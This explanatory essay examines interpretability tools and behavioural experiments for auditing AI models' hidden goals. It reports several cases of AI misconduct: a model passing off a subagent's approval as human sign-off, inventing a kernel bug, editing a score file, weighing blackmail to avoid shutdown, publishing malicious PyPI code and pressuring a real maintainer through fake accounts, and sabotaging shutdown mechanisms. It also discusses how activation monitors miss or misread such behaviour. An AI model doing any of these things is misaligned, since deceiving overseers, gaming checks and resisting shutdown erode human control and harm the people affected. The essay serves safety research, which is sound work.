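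Like "desperate", "fake" and "secretly" don't name an outcome, so they are the weakest evidence of a goal. To separate knowledge of cheating from a disposition to cheat, researchers could train another model on just as many documents about coding cheats, written from the point of view of the people who catch them. If "fake" and "secretly" were just as active when that model began an honest reply, they would reflect the subject of the documents rather than a disposition to cheat. Researchers could also remove these concepts from the cheating model and see whether it cheated less.

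### Explanations that a second model can check

The J-lens doesn't show how the words it lists relate to one another. Sentences could, and two recent tools produce them.

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente's team published in May 2026, consists of two language models. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, so it should learn to include the information needed to rebuild it.

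The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The Claude versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions leave out a fair amount.

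This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Copies that started without preparation wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After that, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction. This suggests that the verbalizer conveys information through the ordinary meaning of its words rather than a private code.

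To test the tool on a planted goal, the researchers had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of the hidden-objective model. They trained the autoencoder only on general text, without the Oxford documents, but its descriptions mentioned reward models more often as training went on. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, including on generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?"

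Agents that could use the autoencoder and talk to the model identified the root cause without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that called the behaviour a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. It revealed the model's habit of adding chocolate but not the reason, because it had a concept for chocolate in recipes and none for reward-model bias.

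The autoencoder added nothing when agents could search the text from the first stage of training. They often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The autoencoder also didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's odd behaviours. Its results depended on the layer it was trained on. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint picked up concepts related to reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through picked up individual biases but not what connected them.

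A report won if it established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. That is close to finding the goal, but it only shows what the model knew. A model could know that reward models rate chocolate highly and still add chocolate out of habit. The replicated model's behaviour on held-back preferences is better evidence that the knowledge guides what the model does.

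### Who does what, according to whom?

The autoencoder's sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder described the model as aware that even numbers earned the reward, suspicious that it was being tested and still considering both kinds of answer.

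The researchers then tested whether the model used what this description captured. They edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. This made odd answers much more common, while adding a random direction had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the choice. But the edit only changed reward to penalty, so the result doesn't prove that the activation encoded which numbers earned the reward. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

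Descriptions also contain made-up claims, which the researchers call confabulations. When the model read about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a reference to a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims about the text were common and did not become rarer during training. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

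This is a problem for anyone who wants to know who did what. The researchers tested claims about the text, not about roles or motives, but "the agent is faking the log" is more specific than "the subject is a faked log". If more specific claims are less reliable here too, the descriptions are most reliable where they add least to a list of words. Claims about motives are also harder to check, because the auditor can't confirm them by reading the original text.

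The verbalizer's training may also encourage it to attribute a mental life to the model it describes. For the first summaries, the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be thinking about at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this prompt is leading.

The explanation in the audit may also have come partly from the verbalizer, which started as a copy of the planted model and so already had implicit knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have used that knowledge to expand a faint hint in the activation into a full account. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a secret, because the knowledge came from the planted model either way. It matters more to someone who wants to know what was active when the model added the chocolate. They could run the same verbalizer on a clean model's activations and see whether it still mentioned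 Oxford.

These descriptions also take too much compute for constant monitoring. Describing a single activation takes about 500 tokens, and doing this for every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, which is less than many agents produce in one task.

### Asking questions of an activation

The other tool answers questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several models to take activations as input along with a question in plain language. They used about a million examples to train these oracles to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify text, and predict the words before or after a group of activations. All the training activations came from ordinary models, so the oracles had not been trained to find a secret planted by later fine-tuning.

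One test used 20 models that each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions written in an encoded form, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's text. That method started a user message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

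The oracle was less informative about misbehaviour. Karvonen's team trained six models on bad financial, sporting or medical advice, and gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations and the original model's. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers scored an average of 2 out of 5. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject of the training, such as risky finance, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. The agent may have had little more to notice, because the researchers had mixed ordinary chats into the training, which prevented most of the broader misbehaviour.

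A question can also prompt an invented answer. Fraser-Taliente's team trained their own oracles and asked one about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks. Its answer included an invented motive about choosing a memorable brand name. Rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's test score by ten percentage points. For this reason, the team trusts unprompted descriptions more. If an auditor asks whether the coding agent is hiding a fault, the question suggests a plausible answer.

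Oracles can also mislead in other ways. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that an activation can contain a concept the oracle can't put into words, because fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention sabotage is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't planning any. Karvonen and colleagues also observe that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence.

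### Clean baselines and unplanned goals

The most persuasive results on planted goals come from comparing two models on the same prompt, which rules out the prompt's wording as the explanation. The comparison also cancels out words that top both models' lists, such as "ai", "chat" and "bot", which makes the remaining concepts easier to interpret. But the difference reflects everything that changed between the two models, including training on the documents, practice of the behaviour and any goal that resulted. A baseline trained on the same documents but not on the behaviour would isolate more of what an auditor wants to know.

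Comparisons can also make detection look easier than it would be in ordinary use. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs, a love of cats or a secret word. They ran each model and its original on random web text that had nothing to do with the planted property, and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens:

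δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before)

Adding this difference back to the fine-tuned model, at greater strength, made it write text like its training data. A model trained on false facts about baking produced baking manuals when asked for a joke. An agent that could use these traces identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, while the best agent that could only chat with them did so for 39%.

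The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can do slightly better by representing cakes all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text weakened the traces so much that the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. However, some models then learned the planted facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

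"Reward" appearing while a model multiplies two numbers could be a trace of this kind. It is unclear how much this affects the hidden-objective model, whose invented documents were part of a larger body of text. In the reward-hacking model, the words appeared only for coding prompts, but all its documents were about cheating at code. In both cases, a goal that developed gradually during varied training might leave a much fainter signal.

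If a goal were unplanned, the developer would also have no otherwise identical model without the goal for comparison. Earlier versions would differ from the current one in thousands of other ways. Suppose the concept "fake" is more active in the shop's coding agent than in last month's version. The new version may have learned to cheat, or its training may have included more work on detecting fraud.

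MacDiarmid's model is the closest of these to an unplanned case, because it learned to cheat on real training tasks and nobody directly trained its broader misbehaviour. But it had first read documents that explained how to cheat, and that reading had already produced most of the telling words. A model that discovered the same cheats by itself would be a fairer test of whether the words accompany cheating or only reading about it.

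Testing more models would also help, because one model with a planted goal and one baseline aren't enough to estimate how often models without hidden goals would show the same warning signs. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours. Estimating the false positive rate would also require a varied set of models without hidden behaviours, including some trained for legitimate reasons on material about cheating.

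## What active concepts showed in agents at work

Released models have no planted goal to check against, so auditors have to interpret an active concept from what the model read, wrote and did during the session. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several sessions from audits of Claude models. Because these are individual cases, they show which concepts were active during some real misconduct, but not how often the same concepts are active during honest work.

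### Somebody else's fraud and the model's own

In one audit, an auditing agent (a model that stages situations to test another model) told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. Opus chose recent interpretability research. The auditor sent back invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The researchers applied the J-lens at a point inside those results to list the words that the activation made the model more likely to say. The top words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The researchers concluded that Opus had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads.

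In another audit, Opus 4.6 got a subagent, a second model working under its direction, to approve one of its actions. It then used the approval as if a human had given it. The concepts "fake" and "fraud" were active while it wrote the message, and "unsafe" was active when it took the action.

"Fake" and "fraud" were therefore active both when a model detected a fabrication and when a model carried one out. The other words help a little, since "injection" and "poison" suggest an attack from outside. But to be confident which was happening, an observer also had to know who wrote the text at that point, where the approval came from and what the model did with it.

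A log that labels each speaker shows who wrote the text. Opus 4.5 was reading search results, while Opus 4.6 was writing its own message. Knowing the author is useful but not decisive, because an agent may also write about somebody else's fraud. If Opus 4.6 had been warning its user about a forged approval, "fake" and "fraud" could have been just as active on its own words. But the approval came from the model's own subagent, and the model went on to use it, which rules out that explanation.

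Those facts establish the misrepresentation without the J-lens. The lens adds evidence about what Opus 4.6 knew. The model might have believed that a subagent's approval was good enough, but the active concepts "fake" and "fraud" make that less likely. They don't show what the model hoped to achieve, and it may only have wanted to get on with its task.

Opus 4.5 behaved less innocently in its session than the contrast suggests. Its reply ignored the planted results and reported interpretability progress that it had made up. An observer who saw "fake" followed by a false report could easily have concluded that the model was planning to deceive its user. The researchers say the model left the results out because it had recognised them as an injection, which explains the omission but not the made-up progress.

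The user then asked whether Opus had not seen the results. At the question mark, "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure" were active, which the researchers interpret as Opus becoming more candid. These words also describe the subject of the question, so Opus's next reply would be better evidence of candour than the readout.

### An invented bug, an edited score and a silent correction

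Three more sessions come from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In the first, the model had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. When it failed, it decided to insert its own bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" was active at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" was active on the verb "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

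A monitor reading activations could therefore have raised an alarm earlier than one reading only the text. It may not have been much earlier, though, because the "fake" concept active on the word "add" may partly reflect the words the model was about to write. In that case the activation would still be a useful warning, but weaker evidence of a plan that the text would never have revealed.

"Fake" then stayed active while the model wavered between going through with the fabrication and making one more honest attempt. Its activity therefore couldn't show whether the model was considering a fabrication or carrying one out, which was one of the ambiguities in the invented refund example. Finding out which had happened would require checking whether the model changed the code and what it told the user.

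In the second session, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. "Manipulation" was active as it typed the false values, and "realistic" was active in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. The researchers think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. Of all the words in these sessions, this one comes closest to indicating a purpose, because someone who wants to be believed has a reason to make false numbers realistic. But a programmer preparing sample data for a demonstration also wants realistic numbers, so inferring an intent to deceive depends on knowing that this file was supposed to hold real measurements.

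A monitor that flagged "hiding" in the third session would have drawn attention to a real undisclosed change, but only by accident. A tool returned a wrong value, and the model substituted the correct one without telling anyone. "Secret" was active immediately after the wrong value appeared, which fits a decision to conceal the change. But "hiding" was already active at the start of the tool call, before the wrong value came back, so it can't have been a response to the error. The researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. The same instruction could also have contributed to "secret".

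The model's motive is hard to guess here too. It gave the correct value, so it may have been trying to help while following what it took to be an instruction about privacy. A developer could reasonably object to the missing disclosure without deciding whether the model meant to deceive.

The audit of Opus 4.6 also used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The team checked its case studies using methods that included other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. Varying a prompt is a stronger check than getting a matching result from a second tool, because it can show whether the supposed belief changes when the signs of an evaluation change.

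### Blackmail that the model considered but didn't attempt

The blackmail test described earlier makes the gap between a concept and an act easier to measure. In this version, the executive having the affair plans to shut down Claude Sonnet 4.5 that day. Gurnee's team used the J-lens to annotate one transcript, only at points before the model began its reply.

| What the model had just read | Some of the active words |
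| --- | --- |
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (the first part of "blackmail"), "scandal" |
| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| The announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "preservation" |
| A time showing that the shutdown was near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
| The whole prompt | "leverage", "threatening", "murder", "solution" |

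The researchers interpret this sequence as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considering coercion. That is plausible, but an attentive reader with no wish to blackmail anyone would also notice that the affair gave the assistant leverage. An active "leverage" concept therefore doesn't show that the model intended blackmail, just as "murder" doesn't show that it was about to kill the executive.

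The blackmail rates come from a different sample. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, and Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. If the runs were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. The annotated transcript is one example, so it can't show how often "leverage" was active across the 180 runs.

Given the same prompt, an unaltered model computes essentially the same activations every time, and its runs diverge only once it starts choosing words for its reply. A readout taken before then would therefore be the same for all 30 runs of a prompt, whatever the model did afterwards. It might help a developer identify prompts with a higher risk of blackmail, but it couldn't show which runs will involve blackmail.

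"Fake" and "fictional" were also active early in the prompt, because the model had detected that the situation was contrived. To test whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and parts of words, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "mock". They then ran the six scenarios another 30 times each.

| | Unaltered model | With evaluation concepts removed |
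| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs where the model wrote that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs with attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Without the edit, the model typically began its reasoning by identifying the scenario as a test of its ethics. With the edit, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a few runs it decided that blackmail was its only workable option. Awareness of being tested had therefore helped restrain the model. Other things did too, because it still declined in over 90% of the edited runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

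The edit may have affected more than this awareness, because the list included the fragments "hypoth" and "fals", which could also matter when a model considers a hypothesis or checks whether a claim is false. But after the edit, the model stopped mentioning a test in its written reasoning and started treating the threat as genuine, which supports the researchers' explanation.

In this experiment, "fake" belonged to a group of concepts that made blackmail less likely. A monitor that treated it as a sign of misconduct would have flagged a concept that was helping to prevent misconduct. In the self-approval case, however, "fake" accompanied the misconduct. A developer therefore can't treat "fake" as equally suspicious in every case, even within one company's models.

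The claim that the model might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down depends mostly on what it did and wrote in the 13 runs. The active words suggested a possibility worth testing, and the evidence came from changing the concepts and observing the behaviour.

### Concealment and calm in Mythos Preview

A system card is a developer's report of its tests on a new model. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a blog post about the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case where concepts related to concealment were active as the model wrote cleanup code. A second tool labelled this "avoiding detection". The model mentioned neither rules nor deception in its visible reasoning.

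The claim about motive rests much more heavily on activations here than in the self-approval case. Programmers routinely write cleanup code to remove temporary files, so the code alone doesn't show why the model wrote it. According to the post, the tools can hallucinate, but the agreement between them is hard to dismiss. I would give more weight to a comparison with sessions where the same model tidied up after honest work. If the concealment concepts were inactive in those sessions, the case for a motive would be considerably stronger.

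The post also reports steering experiments on earlier versions of the model, in which Anthropic changed the strength of emotion and persona concepts and counted destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Models steered to be more relaxed took more of these actions. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, adding "calm" had reduced blackmail. Calm may make a model less likely to take desperate measures but also less careful about routine risks, so a developer would need to know the task before treating calm as reassuring.

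### What Mythos 5 believed during a real attack

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which require them to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

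Anthropic initially said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. A fuller assessment that September drew on several kinds of evidence about Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. It now attributed the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

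| Kind of evidence | What Anthropic found |
| --- | --- |
| Written reasoning during the attack | The model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in 1% of actions and treated it as part of the simulation in 72% |
| Separate copies shown each piece of evidence alone | They judged 79% of it to be from real systems |
| Reruns with added evidence that the target was real | At the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, it said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often |
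| Questions about possible harm | The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% when the question was described as private |
| Template lens | Words such as "perhaps" were active at 11.6% of tokens in sentences calling the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a matched control |
| Natural language autoencoder | Descriptions indicated a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated |

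The first three rows, which don't use activations, support the claim that the model's reasoning was biased. The model could recognise the evidence in isolation but rarely did so during the attack, and taking the evidence more seriously barely changed its actions. The activation readings are relevant to an additional claim, that the model privately doubted what it was writing.

These results only weakly support that claim. The likelihood ratio for the template-lens result is 11.6/8.2, or about 1.4, well below 3, the threshold under which evidence counts as weak by Poldrack's convention. The autoencoder's 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder describes a real environment when a model is in a simulation and says so. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves but notes that they point to the same conclusion as the model's inconsistent answers to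 questions.

The autoencoder also produced some descriptions that sound like statements of motive. Of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which Mythos 5 insisted that its environment was simulated, 103 (4%) repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalisation, such as the model "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may simply describe the text. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued afterwards. Even a full sentence about purpose may therefore not show whether the purpose is the model's or only part of the argument it is writing.

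In a second incident, an unreleased research model broke into outside systems after its intended target shut down. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not attack a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. Ten of the 210 produced a stable signal of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. Comparing these two groups is the right approach, but the second may be too small. If the model stopped in only the other 15 of the 225 answers, we would expect fewer than one signal at the same rate, so finding none would tell us very little.

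Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises. It based that conclusion largely on the fact that they kept working towards the hidden data and none tried to conceal what it had done. A rerun of the research model's session also suggests that the model was trying to finish its task and lacked an acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic added a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

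### The AI Security Institute incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. In the most serious run, the model submitted a malicious change to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

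During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had attacked these people because it thought they were simulated. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model resume the task, with a simulator responding to its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

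After about four edits, the model usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

The model's written reasoning was often no more reliable as a guide to its conduct. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the justifications they classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach to the task is acceptable.

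Their claims about motive are based on the edited reruns, the written reasoning and the model's answers. This evidence doesn't settle whether the model represented the maintainer as a real person throughout the attack, without this affecting its actions, or formed that representation only when somebody asked. Activations could help answer that question. A monitor built to detect whether the model recognised a real victim might have worked during the attack in the first case, but in the second it would have found nothing until an investigator interrupted.

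Newer models attacked less often in these tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. One explanation is better training. The other, the institute's, is that newer models more often recognise an evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. The blackmail experiment suggests a way to test this, by removing the newer models' concepts for evaluation. If they then attacked more often, the institute's explanation would become more likely.

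### From an alarm to an investigation

Auditors can spend weeks on one incident, but a company monitoring its agents has to decide quickly which sessions to examine. In October 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which activation probes are followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further stage of automated investigation and, finally, a human response. OpenAI says the system is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates.

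This arrangement treats a probe's alarm as a reason to investigate, which is sensible because most alarms can be false when deception is rare. In the earlier example, 100,000 episodes produced 5,085 alarms, of which only 90 concerned deception. If a reviewing model upheld 90% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 181 alarms would remain, 81 of them correct.

| Stage | Deceptive episodes | Innocent episodes | Share that are deceptive |
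| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All episodes | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Upheld by the reviewer | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

People would then have about 181 cases to examine, nearly half of them real. But this improvement requires the reviewer to use evidence that the probe doesn't. If both respond to the subject of fraud, the reviewer will uphold many of the same false alarms. In the self-approval case, a useful reviewer would check who issued the approval. In the prompt-injection case, it would check where the suspicious text came from and compare the model's reply with what the model had found.

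Further review can't catch a case the probes never flagged, so a developer also has to look at unflagged sessions. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. The tests can show whether the system catches known problems, but OpenAI needs ordinary traffic to find out how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

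A human reviewer may confirm what an agent did without learning why. Knowing what it did is often enough for a company to stop the agent. The motive matters more when the company decides what to change in training or judges whether the agent is likely to cause harm in a different job.

Anthropic is similarly cautious in its September assessment. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, and is less certain about interpretability results. When its two interpretability tools indicate similar concepts, it treats the agreement as meaningful evidence that the activations contained those concepts, a narrower claim than one about intent.

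*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Opus 4.6 sessions less carefully. It introduces all four as cases in which the lens finds words related to deceptive or norm-violating intent. That description fits the session with the edited score better than the one with the silent correction, where the researchers themselves traced "hiding" to an instruction in the prompt.

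## Experiments that tell rival goals apart

Researchers can use logs, reviewers and active concepts to establish what an agent did, and still have several possible explanations for why it did it. To choose between them, they can change the situation so that the rival goals lead to different actions.

Ward and colleagues discuss an example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. An agent that wanted the coin and one that wanted to reach the end of the level would have played these levels the same way, so no number of recordings from them could have shown which goal this agent had. When researchers then put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

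### Intention as something to test

The test by which Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car has a formal version. It compares the plan an agent followed, π, with another plan it could have followed, π̂. The agent intended a set of outcomes Y if:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

U is the agent's utility, a number for how much it values what happens, and E is the average utility it expects given its beliefs. If the other plan would have been at least as good as π with Y guaranteed, then the agent chose π in order to bring about Y.

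Suppose the coding agent gains 10 if the refund tests pass by morning and loses 1 by writing in the expected answers. Writing them in is then worth 9, and leaving the code alone is worth 0. If the tests were certain to pass anyway, leaving the code alone would be worth 10, which is more than 9, so the agent intended to make the tests pass. The fabrication also causes some customers to get the wrong refund. If that were certain to happen anyway, leaving the code alone would still be worth 0, so the wrong refunds are a side effect.

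Y must also be the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test. This excludes side effects but allows the agent to have more than one reason for acting. Suppose a good rating and a met deadline are worth 6 each to the agent, and fabricating still subtracts 1. Fabricating is then worth 11. If only one of the two outcomes is guaranteed, leaving the code alone is worth 6, so the agent would still fabricate. If both are guaranteed, leaving the code alone is worth 12, so it would not. The agent intended both outcomes, but an experimenter who guaranteed them one at a time would have seen no change in its behavior.

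Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In another of Ward's examples, Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend this death.

Researchers cannot directly observe a real agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a version that needs only behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome in the agent's actual situation. If the agent then acts differently, it intended that outcome. The two versions agree for an agent that always finds the best plan and changes plan only when it benefits, a condition that language models meet only roughly.

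A developer testing the coding agent would have to choose carefully which outcome to guarantee. Under most explanations of the fabrication, passing the tests is a step toward the agent's goal, so guaranteeing that they pass would stop the fabrication whatever that goal was.

| Change to the situation | Agent wants a good rating | Agent wants to hide its own fault | Agent thinks the shop wants sample results |
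| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A colleague has already made the tests pass | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The reviewer's rating is already final | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The shop will replace the code, and nobody will read the old version | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The shop explains that the results will control real refunds | Continues | Continues | Stops |

An agent that was racing the deadline and planned to confess would stop in the first version and continue in the other three. That pattern matches no column, so the developer would know that the list of explanations was incomplete. But an agent that wanted a good rating only so that the shop would keep using it would match the rating column exactly. To distinguish it from an agent that wanted the rating for its own sake, the developer would need another version, in which ratings no longer affect whether the shop keeps the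 agent. The concept "fake" could be active in every version, because the agent reads about the pretend bank in all of them.

Ward's team tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

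Another trial gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. More plausibly, GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence revealed what the text was about or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. The sentence was supposed to change only whether the user knew how to make C-4.

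### To survive or to finish the task

The best-known dispute over a model's motive began with an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed that instruction.

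The models' resistance to shutdown could come from self-preservation or from trying to finish the problems, which also requires staying on. The researchers tried to separate the two motives by warning each model that it was the only copy and would never run again if shut down. Resistance rose substantially in every model they tested this way. They cautioned that the warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

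In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) varied the instructions in a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times. Gemini had to keep requesting maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut Gemini down. If it requested another problem as instructed, it would lose the chance to submit its answers.

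| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it might be shut down and must comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown requested only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

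OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The measure is strict, because a model that looked through its files before complying counted as a failure. The 7% therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

The last version is close to Ward's test. It guarantees that the model can finish the maths, and the resistance disappears. A model resisting in order to survive should have resisted after the maths too. Gemini's written reasoning is also evidence against a survival motive. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress.

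The version with the threat of being wiped is weaker evidence. The researchers added the threat only to instructions that had already ended the resistance, so a clear order might have overridden a mild wish to survive. Palisade had added its warning to weaker instructions and saw resistance rise. Google DeepMind accepts that both sets of results are compatible with a mild preference for survival, but considers the environment too sensitive to wording to measure it.

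The original researchers agree that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, and they point out that they never claimed to have found a survival drive. But they object that ambiguity doesn't explain everything. In their tests, codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, prevented shutdown 47% of the time when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Resistance increased when they put the instruction in the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to rank above the user's message. Harder maths problems made almost no difference, so the models probably weren't resisting just because the easy problems made them suspect a hidden puzzle.

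A commenter on Palisade's post tested a more specific version of the task-completion explanation, that these models act as if an unseen grader were scoring them, as in training. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that models earned points for shutting down once the shutdown notice arrived. With this prompt, no model resisted in more than 1% of runs. When the prompt added that the model would never run again, no model resisted in more than 2%. The commenter had adjusted the wording using two of the models, but o3 was not one of them, and it never resisted under either prompt.

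Schlatter and colleagues later tested thirteen leading models. The three most capable resisted shutdown 88–95% of the time, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The paper accepts this as some support for the claim that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but objects that resisting did no significant harm in the task.

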